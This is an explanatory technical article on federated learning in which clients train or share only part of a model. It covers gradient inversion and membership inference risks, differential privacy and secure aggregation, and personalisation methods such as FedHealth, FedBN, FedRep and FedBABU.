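# Training and sharing only part of a model in federated learning: adaptation, personalisation, communication and privacy

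## Federated learning and what a client's update reveals

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Each client, such as a phone, watch, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted phones to learn from typed text and photographs without uploading either. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on federated learning, lists Google's keyboard, healthcare and finance among its later uses.

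The raw data stays with the client, but the client computes its update from that data, so whoever receives the update can try to reconstruct the data from it. How well this works depends partly on which parts of the model the client trains and which it sends. Many systems train or send only some parts, mostly for reasons that have little to do with privacy.

### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. The loss measures the model's error on some data, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would grow if each parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

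McMahan and colleagues call their procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round runs like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights w.
2. Each chosen client k splits its nₖ records into batches of size B. For each batch it replaces w with w − η∇ℓ(w), where ℓ is the loss on the batch and η is the learning rate. It passes through its data E times.
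3. The client returns its new weights. The server knows the old ones, so it also knows the difference, which is the client's update.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting each client in proportion to nₖ, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

If each client passes once through its data as a single batch, it takes one step, and averaging the clients' weights is equivalent to averaging their gradients. This special case is called FedSGD. A client with 600 records that makes five passes in batches of 10 takes 300 steps.

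Those extra steps save rounds. McMahan and colleagues trained a small image network to 99% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the digits shuffled and split evenly among 100 clients. FedSGD needed 626 rounds, and FedAvg with the 300-step setting needed 20. When they sorted the digits so that most clients held only two of the ten, FedSGD needed 483 rounds and the same FedAvg setting needed 229. Clients whose data follow different distributions, a condition called data heterogeneity, pull the model in different directions between averages, and with the sorted digits some FedAvg settings needed more rounds than FedSGD.

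### Leaving part of the model out

The four steps don't require every layer to take part. Clients send their updates for shared parameters to the server, which averages them. Frozen parameters stay fixed during training, so they have no updates. Personal parameters are trained on the client's own data and stay on the client. A system can also alternate which shared layers clients send, so that each layer is sent only in some rounds.

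| Pattern | What the client does with the layer | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained | Leaves the weights at the values it received, often from earlier training on public data | No update in any round; it usually knows the weights, having sent them |
| Trained but never sent | Trains the weights on its own data and keeps them | Nothing from this layer; the updates of shared layers still depend on it, through weights the server does not know |
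| Sent only in some rounds | Trains and sends the layer when its turn comes; between turns it either rests the layer or goes on training it locally | An ordinary update when the turn comes, possibly with several rounds of training folded into it; nothing in between |

People confuse frozen layers, personal layers and layers sent only in some rounds because any of them can be missing from a client's message in a given round. A frozen layer is not trained on the client's data, whereas a personal layer is trained on that data but never sent. If a layer is sent every fifth round, the server receives nothing for that layer for four rounds and then receives a full update.

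One motive for partial training is adaptation to a new domain. When a model trained on one population is used on another, the client keeps the general-purpose early layers and retrains the later ones. FedHealth, a system for wearable sensors, does this for each new wearer. Another motive is personalisation. When clients' data differ, a single averaged model may not suit any of them especially well, so systems such as FedRep keep the final layers on each client. A third motive is to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and they cite earlier work by Shokri and Shmatikov that cut traffic by sharing only a subset of the parameters in each round.

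A smaller message looks like a smaller leak. Whether it is one depends on what a single layer's gradient contains.

### Why a gradient contains the input

Take a fully connected layer, one in which every output depends on every input: z = Wx + b. Let d be the output error, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a tiny amount raises zᵢ by xⱼ times that amount, so the gradient for Wᵢⱼ is dᵢxⱼ. Raising the bias bᵢ moves zᵢ one for one, so the gradient for bᵢ is dᵢ. In matrix form,

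gradient for W = d xᵀ,  gradient for b = d.

The weight gradient is the outer product of the error and the input, so each of its rows is the input scaled by the corresponding entry of the bias gradient.

Suppose x = (3, 1, 2) and d = (0.5, −1). The client sends the rows (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (−3, −1, −2), together with the bias gradient (0.5, −1). Dividing the first row by 0.5 gives (3, 1, 2), as does dividing the second by −1. The server can therefore recover x without a search or any knowledge of the data. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) prove in *Inverting Gradients* that this works regardless of the layer's position or what surrounds it, provided that at least one entry of d is not zero. If the layer has no bias, the server can recover the proportions of x but not its scale. The first row, for example, is x at half size, so a photograph recovered from it would have the wrong brightness.

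The meaning of x depends on the layer's position. In the first layer it is the raw record, and in deeper layers it is a list of features, the network's internal description of the record. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, and end with fully connected ones, so the division gives the server features rather than pixels. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, still recover the picture by starting from the input of the first fully connected layer and working back algebraically through the convolutions.

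Labels are even easier to recover. With the usual loss for classification, the output error of the last layer is the predicted probability of each class, with one subtracted for the true class, so only the true class gets a negative entry. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses this to recover the label of a single record from the gradient. The first layer can also leak text. McMahan and colleagues had already warned in a footnote that if a model's input is a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of its gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

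### What the server is willing to do

The server is the natural attacker because it receives the clients' updates. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the clients' data from those updates. It does not tamper with the model, the loss function or the training procedure. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) takes this as the assumption behind most deployed systems. A malicious server also alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more.

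The division above shows that this takes few changes to the model. Geiping and colleagues point out that such a server could place a fully connected layer at the front of the network, or keep the design and set the convolutions to pass the image through unchanged. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, ran an attack that inserts a layer. With 1,000 extra neurons, it exactly recovered 61 of the 64 photographs in a client's training batch, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

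Guo and colleagues nonetheless call such attacks impractical, because a client that inspects the model will notice the foreign layer. That is true of crude alterations, but Geiping and colleagues also describe a subtler one that is hard for a user to spot. Swapping two rows of the last layer makes the client train towards the wrong label, which enlarges the gradient. A client can detect either kind of alteration only if it checks the model before training it.

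### When several records share a gradient

Clients rarely train on one record at a time. Suppose the batch also contains a second input, x′ = (1, 5, 0), with output error d′ = (0.5, 0), where the zero means that ReLU switched off the second neuron for this input. The summed gradient has rows (2, 3, 1) and (−3, −1, −2), with bias gradient (1, −1). Averaging would halve all of these values but leave their ratios unchanged. Dividing the first row by its bias gradient, 1, gives (2, 3, 1), the midpoint of the two inputs. Dividing the second row by −1 still gives x = (3, 1, 2), because only x activated the second neuron.

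*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that, in general, the batch gradient of a fully connected layer, when suitably scaled, is an affine combination of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. Some weights can be negative, so the mixture need not resemble any of the inputs.

The *SPEAR* attack (2024) showed that mixing a batch's records in one gradient protects an honest client less than it had long seemed to. The weight gradient of a batch of b records is the product of an error matrix and an input matrix, and has rank at most b. Many pairs of matrices give the same product, but the zeros that ReLU leaves in the error matrix identify the true pair. The attack recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet images exactly, though the computation it needs grows exponentially with b.

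*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a less demanding method. In the example, the server already has x from the second neuron. It runs x through its own copy of the model and tries each possible label until the predicted error matches the observed one, which gives x's contribution to the first neuron. Subtracting that contribution leaves the row (0.5, 2.5, 0) and the bias entry 0.5, and dividing the row by the bias entry gives another record, (1, 5, 0). Each record recovered this way can expose another. From a single round of FedSGD, an honest-but-curious server recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

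The setting favoured the attack because the network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and random starting weights. The attack also needs a fully connected first layer, which is rare in image networks but common in networks for tabular data.

### Gradient matching

Where algebra gives out, search can take over. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, begin with a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′, both random noise. They compute the gradient that this pair would produce and then adjust the pair, step by step, to bring that gradient closer to the observed gradient g:

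minimise ‖∇ℓ(x′, y′) − g‖² over x′ and y′.

This is gradient matching, and most later attacks are variations on it. Geiping and colleagues compare only the directions of the two gradients, arguing that their lengths mostly reflect how far training has progressed. They also penalise abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, since real photographs have few. Newer attacks use generative models as a stronger guide to what a plausible picture looks like. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces this development and the extension of gradient matching to large batches, several rounds and text.

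If the client sends only some layers, the server matches only those, and g gets shorter. Du and colleagues prove that when the gradient has fewer entries than the batch has input values, at least one false input produces exactly the same gradient, so the gradient alone cannot identify the input with certainty. Sending few parameters is not necessarily safe, however, because the theorem applies only below that threshold. A single first-layer neuron with its bias already has one more gradient entry than a single record has values, and the example above needed only those entries.

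Reports of these attacks rely on two scores. The usual one for images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, where a higher value means the reconstruction is closer to the original. With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.001 gives 30 dB. PSNR is an imperfect guide to what a person would recognise. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one but scored lower.

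For text, the score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the original is "the patient has a mild fever" and the reconstruction is "the patient had mild fever", the longest common sequence is "the patient mild fever". Its four words are 4/6 of the original and 4/5 of the reconstruction, and the score is usually the harmonic mean of these fractions, 8/11 or about 0.73. Identical texts score 1. ROUGE-L doesn't weigh words by importance, so a reconstruction can score well while missing the one word that mattered, or score badly when that is the only word it recovers.

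The early results depend on the conditions in which they were obtained. Zhu and colleagues recovered images almost perfectly, and they recovered three sentences from a conference website nearly word for word through BERT, a language model. For the images, they had replaced ReLU with a smoother function, removed the strides (the skips in the filters' sliding) and used random weights. When Geiping and colleagues tried the squared distance on a trained ResNet, a standard image network, it averaged 6.90 dB on small colour pictures, compared with 13.95 dB for their own method. They also attacked a batch of 100 such pictures and found that most were lost but a few remained easy to recognise, which an average score over the batch would hide.

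### When the client takes many steps

FedAvg seems to make the attacker's task harder still. After T steps the update is

w₀ − w_T = η (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{T−1}),

where each g is a gradient at a different set of weights. The server knows only the first and last weights. Matching the whole update against one gradient at w₀ compares unlike things, and the mismatch grows with T.

Guo and colleagues concluded that realistic FedAvg by itself resists gradient matching. On CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, their best result was about 15 dB, even when the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes. Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reconstructions failed when clients took about four or more local steps.

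Guo and colleagues used the attack that Geiping and colleagues had published in 2020. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, ran the same attack against updates of 100 local steps on CIFAR-100 and also got 15.01 dB. Their own method reached 26.52 dB. At 250 steps, the figures were 12.28 dB for the older attack and 23.20 dB for theirs. Their method draws a curve between the two known sets of weights, adjusts the curve during the attack, and matches the update against an average of gradients at seven points along it. Much of the protection that local steps seemed to offer therefore came from the weakness of the older attack. It is unclear how much protection remains in larger models, because Ghosh and Bhattacharya attacked small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, whereas Guo and colleagues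 attacked an 18-layer ResNet.

### Membership inference

An attacker may want to learn only whether a given record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the data come from patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes passive membership inference, which only observes updates, from the active form, which tampers with the model to provoke a revealing response. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The server has white-box access to the layers it shares with the client but not to the client's personal layers.

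### Differential privacy and secure aggregation

Federated learning by itself carries no formal guarantee against any of this, as *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) stresses. Differential privacy supplies one. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

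P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output is then almost as likely without the record as with it. A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts from even odds on membership can guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, so a formal guarantee with a large ε is very weak.

Training provides the guarantee by clipping gradients and adding noise. Clipping scales any gradient longer than a bound C down to length C, so with C = 1 the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Training then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, where σ is the noise multiplier. A larger σ lowers ε, and each additional round raises it. The guarantee covers single records if training clips each record's gradient, and clients if it clips each client's whole update. Clients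 can add the noise themselves, so that the server never holds an update without it. If the server adds the noise after averaging instead, less noise is enough, but the clients have to trust the server.

Noise reduces accuracy. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Gaussian noise of variance 0.001 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 73.3% but did not stop the attack. Variance 0.01 stopped the attack but lowered accuracy to 45.3%. They did not clip, so these figures have no corresponding ε. Geiping and colleagues still concluded that provable differential privacy was the only way to guarantee security.

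Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In a simple version, pairs of clients agree on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If the two updates are 5 and 7 and the secret number is 40, the server receives 45 and −33 and learns only that the updates sum to 12. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) assumes that such cryptography would stop eavesdroppers completely.

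The sum of the clients' updates still depends on their data. Under FedSGD it is the gradient of one large batch, so four clients with 32 records each produce a batch of 128. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered almost all of a batch that size when the first layer was fully connected. In LOKI, an attack described by Guo and colleagues, a malicious server does better by sending each client different filters, so that the clients' contributions land in separate entries of the sum. Secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference either, so designers usually combine it with differential privacy. Each client adds a share of the noise, and the server sees only the noisy total.

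## Adapting a shared model to a new wearer or hospital: FedHealth and FedBN

A model usually does worse on data that differs from its training data. Researchers call this difference a domain shift. The training data is the source domain, and the setting where the model must now work is the target domain. For example, a new wearer walks with a different gait, and a second hospital's scanner produces images with different contrast. The scanner difference is an input shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct answers stay the same. In a label shift, the classes occur in different proportions, as when one clinic sees far more pneumonia than another.

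Adapting a shared model takes local data, and a single wearer has little. Retraining every weight on a few hundred examples risks overfitting, where the network fits those examples but fails on new ones. Designers therefore freeze some layers and retrain the rest, and they have to choose which to freeze.

### Why lower layers usually stay fixed

The usual answer is to freeze the lower layers, those nearest the input. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. With one or two copied layers, the resulting network did as well as one trained entirely on B. With three it did slightly worse, and with four or more, clearly worse. The first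 layer of an image network detects edges and patches of colour, which any photograph contains, while each output of the last layer stands for one class.

Some of the accuracy lost by freezing half a network has nothing to do with a change of domain. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze layers copied from a network and retrained the rest on the same data that network had learned from. Accuracy still dropped, most of all when they cut the network after layer 4 or 5. The frozen features suited the task, but neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and retraining the upper layers did not restore that fit. Letting the copied layers keep learning removed the loss, but that experiment had about 645,000 training images.

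### How FedHealth adapts a model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *FedHealth*, applied the rule to wearable sensors. Their system works in four steps:

1. The server trains a cloud model on public data.
2. It sends the model to the users, who may be people or organisations, and each user trains it on their own data.
3. The users encrypt their models and upload them, and the server merges them into a new cloud model.
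4. Each user downloads the new cloud model, freezes its convolutional layers and retrains the fully connected ones on their own data.

The cycle repeats as new data come in. The network is small, with two convolutional layers, two pooling layers (which summarise neighbouring values and have no weights) and three fully connected layers.

In step 4 the user minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a second term, the correlation-alignment or CORAL loss:

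Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + η · ℓ_CORAL,  with ℓ_CORAL = (1 / 4d²) · ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F.

C_S and C_T are the d × d covariance matrices of the source and target. The squared norm ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries, and η is the weight on the term, which Chen, Wang and colleagues set to 0.01. Suppose d = 2, C_S has rows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and C_T has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The difference has entries 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their squares add up to 1.5. Dividing by 4d² = 16 gives a loss of about 0.09.

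The formula comes from *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016), which used it for a different purpose. Sun and Saenko computed one covariance from the network's features for labelled source pictures and another from its features for unlabelled target pictures, and minimised the loss to bring the two sets of features closer together. A network could reduce this loss to zero by mapping every picture to the same point, so they trained with the classification loss as well. On a standard test with 31 kinds of office object, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The loss compares only covariances, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. For example, the loss is zero if the target features equal the source features plus a constant.

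A FedHealth user has no source data from which to compute source features, so Chen, Wang and colleagues compute the covariances from the weights of the cloud model and the user's model instead. The resulting term penalises the retrained layer when the correlations among its weights drift from those in the cloud model. It uses no inputs, although they describe it as aligning the inputs' statistics. FedHealth also needs labels from the user, which Deep CORAL was designed to do without, so a real wearer would have to tell the device when they were climbing stairs, for example.

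### What five test subjects can show

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested FedHealth on the UCI Smartphone data. Thirty volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore the same model of phone at the waist while they walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The researchers trained the cloud model on 25 of them and treated the other five as isolated users. On those five, FedHealth averaged 99.4% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the cloud model without adaptation, a condition they call NoFed.

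NoFed omits two parts of FedHealth, the merging of the five users' models and the local retraining. The paper reports no run in which users retrain the cloud model without first uploading anything, so we can't tell how much of the 5.3-point difference comes from federation. The researchers also didn't try retraining all the layers in step 4, which would have tested whether freezing some of them helps. They replaced the CORAL loss with another measure of the distance between domains in one test and with plain fine-tuning in another. On average, the versions with local retraining beat the unadapted model by about 4 points, so most of the gain probably comes from retraining on the wearer's own data and little from the alignment term. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler method, also averaged 94.1% and beat the unadapted network on four of the five people.

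All five people gained, by between 3.9 and 7.4 points. If adaptation helped and harmed people equally often, there would still be a 1 in 32 chance of all five gaining. At the usual 95% level, the result is compatible with as many as 45% of wearers ending up worse off. The result is even weaker evidence about people unlike the volunteers, such as patients with Parkinson's disease, who are mostly older and move differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues hoped to extend the system to detecting the disease.

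### What the FedHealth server receives

In FedHealth, users upload whole models in step 3, and each device freezes layers only in step 4. Partial training therefore saves no communication and hides nothing from the server. If the server could read the uploads, it could attack the update of every layer, including the first fully connected layer, whose gradient reveals its input.

FedHealth's privacy claim relies entirely on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read. Chen, Wang and colleagues state that sharing parameters this way leaks no user data, but they did not test this by attacking the system.

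### FedBN: keeping the normalisation layers at home

FedBN adapts to each client during federated training, with no separate step afterwards. It relies on batch normalisation, a layer that many image networks place after each convolution. For each feature, the layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch and keeps running averages of them for use after training.

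Suppose a feature has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 at one hospital, and mean 60 and standard deviation 10 at another. A value one standard deviation above the mean is 120 at the first and 70 at the second, and normalising with each hospital's own statistics turns both into 1. FedAvg would average the two hospitals' statistics, giving a mean of 80 and, if it averages the variances, a standard deviation of about 15.8. The same two values then become about 2.5 and −0.6, so the next layer receives different inputs for the same finding.

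In *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), clients train every layer but keep their batch-normalisation parameters to themselves, and the server averages the rest. These personal parameters make up fewer than 6,000 of the roughly 14 million trainable parameters in the network that Li and colleagues used for digits, and the server still receives an update for every weight matrix. Li and colleagues expected that withholding the normalisation parameters would make attacks harder, but they did not test this, and what batch statistics reveal is a separate question.

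The FedBN paper also proves that FedBN trains at least as fast as FedAvg in a simplified case: a very wide two-layer network with one local step per round. Training speed increases with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how similarly the network treats each pair of training examples. FedBN sets the entries for pairs from different clients to zero, which can't lower that eigenvalue. For example, if two clients hold one example each and the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its smallest eigenvalue is 1. Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero raises it to 2. The proof covers how fast the training loss falls, not accuracy on new data.

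Li and colleagues gave each client data from one source, such as one digit collection, one camera, one drawing style or one medical institution. The medical task was to distinguish people with autism from controls by their brain activity. The table gives their average accuracies across clients, in per cent.

| Data | Clients | Each client alone | FedAvg | FedBN | Where FedBN did not win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
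| Digits | 5 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 85.2 | – |
| Objects, Office-Caltech10 | 4 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 70.5 | – |
| Objects, DomainNet | 6 | 42.8 | 41.5 | 48.0 | Quickdraw: 71.3, against 73.1 alone |
| Brain scans, ABIDE | 4 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 68.7 | University of Michigan: 68.6, against 70.7 with FedAvg |

On the object data, FedAvg did worse on average than training each client alone, while FedBN did better. FedBN's gain over FedAvg was largest for clients whose data differed most from the rest. Accuracy on photographs of house numbers, which look least like the other digits, rose from 62.9% to 71.0%, while accuracy on handwritten MNIST digits rose by less than a percentage point. The gain on the medical data was small. The clients also had little data, with 743 images each for the digits and only 62 for Office-Caltech10. When Li and colleagues gave the digit clients ten times as much data, two of the five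 did better alone than with FedBN, though one of them by only 0.05 points.

FedBN suits shifts in the inputs because a change of contrast or brightness mostly moves and stretches the features, which normalisation undoes. It can do harm when the clients' label proportions differ. Suppose one client holds mostly 1s and another mostly 8s, and some feature responds to closed loops. The feature's average is low at the first client and high at the second because their digits differ. Subtracting each client's own average then makes a typical 1 and a typical 8 look alike, which removes information the classifier needs. Li and colleagues did not examine this case, since their definition of feature shift holds the label proportions equal.

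A hospital that joins during training can take the shared layers and learn its own normalisation. A hospital that only uses the finished model has no learned scale and shift, so Li and colleagues give it the average of the existing clients' scales and shifts and let it compute its own means and variances. On two sets of distorted digits this beat FedAvg by about one point, but the clients must release parameters that FedBN otherwise keeps private.

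### Which layers to retrain

FedHealth retrains the top of the network, while FedBN personalises the small batch-normalisation layers throughout it. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared the options directly, without federation, by retraining one block at a time on a small target set. The first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block when the classes contained new subtypes, and the last layer when the link between features and labels had changed. On medical images from hospitals absent from the original training, retraining only the first, embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for retraining everything and 90.1% for retraining only the last layer.

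FedHealth's rule would have trained the wrong layers there. The lower layers still fitted in Yosinski and colleagues' experiment because only the classes changed and the images were of the same kind, whereas a new hospital has different-looking images of the same classes. It is unclear which case a new wearer resembles, because Chen, Wang and colleagues tested only one arrangement. Lee and colleagues also found that the advantage of training the first block on corrupted images shrank as the amount of target data grew.

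The order in which a client retrains the layers also matters. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) had each client adapt its own copy of a model trained with FedAvg. Some clients retrained all layers at once, while others retrained the head (the final classifying layer) before the whole network. On five collections of digits, both methods reached about 91% accuracy on the client's own data. On other clients' data, retraining everything at once gave 67.9%, and starting with the head gave 82.8%. When the head fits the client badly, its errors flow back into the lower layers and distort features that all clients share. Fitting the head first makes those errors smaller. This matters to a hospital because its next patients may resemble another hospital's.

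Results from 2026 are mixed for methods that fix in advance which layers stay local. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 federated methods on nine tasks of outlining organs, vessels or tumours in medical images. Methods with local batch normalisation, including FedBN, consistently beat those that train a single shared model, though no method won on every task. *FedCKA* (Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar, 2026) reported a much worse result for FedBN on detecting objects around a car, with five clients that differed by city, weather and time of day. On the benchmark's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, FedBN reached 0.41 and personal heads 0.43, while clients training alone averaged 0.57.

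Their own method, FedCKA, uses the data to choose which layers to share. After each round of local training, a client runs a few of its examples through its new model and the last global one, and measures how similarly the two models arrange those examples at each layer. It keeps the layers that differ most and shares the others. In the best-scoring version, a layer kept in one round can be shared again in the next. FedCKA scored 0.63, close to the 0.66 of a model trained on all the data in one place. Cooperation mattered most for the client with rainy nights in Singapore, which had 13 training scenes. It scored 0.08 alone and 0.33 with even plain FedAvg, though both figures are rough because there were only three test scenes.

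Personalisation can't remove every gap between hospitals. *MedFL-Stress* (2026) simulated differences in the appearance of brain scans and measured how far the worst-served hospital fell behind. In one run, the gap was 0.055 even when a single model was trained on all the data together, and federation added 0.030.

### A new head on a frozen pretrained model

Many systems now start from a large model already trained on millions of images, freeze it and train only a new head. For a typical image model of 86 million parameters and a five-way diagnosis, this would shrink a federated update to fewer than 4,000 parameters.

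Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, tested how much performance this loses under a domain shift, again without federation. They adapted eight pretrained models to chest X-rays of adults and then tested them on X-rays of children. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. On children, training only the head averaged 60.7%, training the last block as well averaged 65.8%, and retraining everything averaged 69.0%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) likewise reports that training the head alone scored lowest of all its strategies, at 59.5%.

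The models behind these averages differed widely. MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, both pretrained on medical images with text, did best on children when the researchers trained only a new head, and further retraining made them worse. RAD-DINO, pretrained on chest X-rays alone, stayed near 80% whatever the researchers retrained. BioViL-T, also a medical model, improved from 39.2% with a new head to 68.2% with full retraining. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026), which builds heads on frozen features in a single federated round, similarly finds that simple heads do well when the pretrained features suit the data and do worse when the images are corrupted or the pretraining came from another domain.

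A hospital also can't tell from the source data how many layers to train. With only a new head, BioViL-T scored 80.7% on adults, well above the general-purpose model CLIP at 73.2%, but it did worse than guessing on children. Choosing which layers to train requires labelled examples from the new population, and these are what a new client has least of.

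## Keeping some layers personal: FedRep, partial personalisation and a phone keyboard

FedHealth adapts a model to each client after joint training has finished. Other methods give each client its own layers during joint training, so that the shared layers learn to work with personal layers that differ between clients. FedBN does this with only the batch-normalisation parameters, a tiny part of the model. Other methods keep the whole head personal, or the whole body, meaning every layer below the head.

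### One objective for shared and personal parameters

Write u for the shared parameters and vᵢ for the personal parameters of client i. The client's model is the pair (u, vᵢ), and Fᵢ(u, vᵢ) is that model's average loss on the client's own data. Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, state the goal of training as

minimise Σᵢ αᵢ Fᵢ(u, vᵢ) over u and v₁, …, vₙ,

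where αᵢ is usually client i's share of all the data. Without the personal parameters this is the objective of FedAvg, and without the shared ones every client trains alone.

Suppose two clients each predict a number from the same ten measurements. Client A's answer is twice the first measurement, and client B's is minus twice that measurement. The best single model averages 2 and −2 and predicts zero for both clients, so its weights do not show that the first measurement matters. A shared layer that picks out the first measurement, with personal heads of 2 and −2, fits both clients exactly. *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, for linear models, a single model can recover only the average of the clients' heads, and its error grows as the heads move apart.

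Whether a client gains from sharing also depends on how much data it has. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Think Locally, Act Globally*, calculate the expected error of a linear model with d weights, trained by M devices with N examples each. Each device's true weights differ from the common ones by random amounts with variance ρ², and the labels carry noise with variance σ². The errors are

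device alone: dσ²/N,  one shared model: ρ²(M − 1)/M + dσ²/(MN).

When a device trains alone, its error comes only from noise. The shared model averages the noise away but cannot fit the differences between devices. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the shared model has the lower error exactly when ρ² < dσ²/N, regardless of the number of devices. With d = 10, N = 100 and σ² = 1, a device training alone has an error of 0.1. A model shared by 100 devices has an error of about 0.05 if ρ² = 0.05, and about 0.30 if ρ² = 0.3. With 1,000 examples per device, training alone would give the lower error in both cases. Liang and colleagues then mix the two models, which trades one source of error against the other.

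### What FedPer, FedRep, LG-FedAvg and FedBABU train and send

| Method | What the client trains in a round | What it sends | The part it does not send |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPer | Body and head together | Body | Personal head |
| FedRep | Head with the body fixed, then body with the head fixed | Body | Personal head |
| LG-FedAvg | Body and head together | Head | Personal body |
| FedBABU | Body only | Body | Frozen random head, which each client trains after federation ends |

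Arivazhagan and colleagues proposed FedPer in 2019. The survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes it as FedAvg with the personal layers left out of the upload. The personal part can include several of the top layers, and *Federated Two Stage Decoupling With Adaptive Personalization Layers* (2023) treats the choice of how many as critical to successful personalisation.

Liang and colleagues proposed LG-FedAvg, which reverses the split by keeping the body on each device and sharing the head. Each body condenses raw data into a short list of features, so the shared head can be small and devices send fewer parameters. Devices with different kinds of input can also have different bodies. A new device, however, has no trained body. Liang and colleagues run its data through all the bodies that other devices have trained and combine the predictions, but this would require those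 devices to release layers that otherwise stay local.

*FedBABU* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2021) grew out of an experiment on why a better shared model can be harder to personalise. The researchers split the CIFAR-100 pictures among 100 clients so that each held at most ten of the hundred classes, trained a model with FedAvg, and then let each client fine-tune it. In one version, the server also held 10% of the clients' data and trained the merged model on it after every round. This raised accuracy before fine-tuning from 14.4% to 19.2% but lowered accuracy after fine-tuning from 62.7% to 49.6%. When the server trained only the body, accuracy after fine-tuning was 60.9%. They concluded that training the head caused the drop, because the head learned distinctions between classes that a given client never sees.

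In FedBABU, all clients keep the same frozen random head until federation ends. A random head can work because it assigns each class a direction, and the body can learn to map pictures of that class to that direction. Oh and colleagues found that a random head did about as well as a trained one when they trained on all the data in one place. The head is not personal during federation, so the server knows its weights. It becomes personal only when each client fine-tunes it afterwards.

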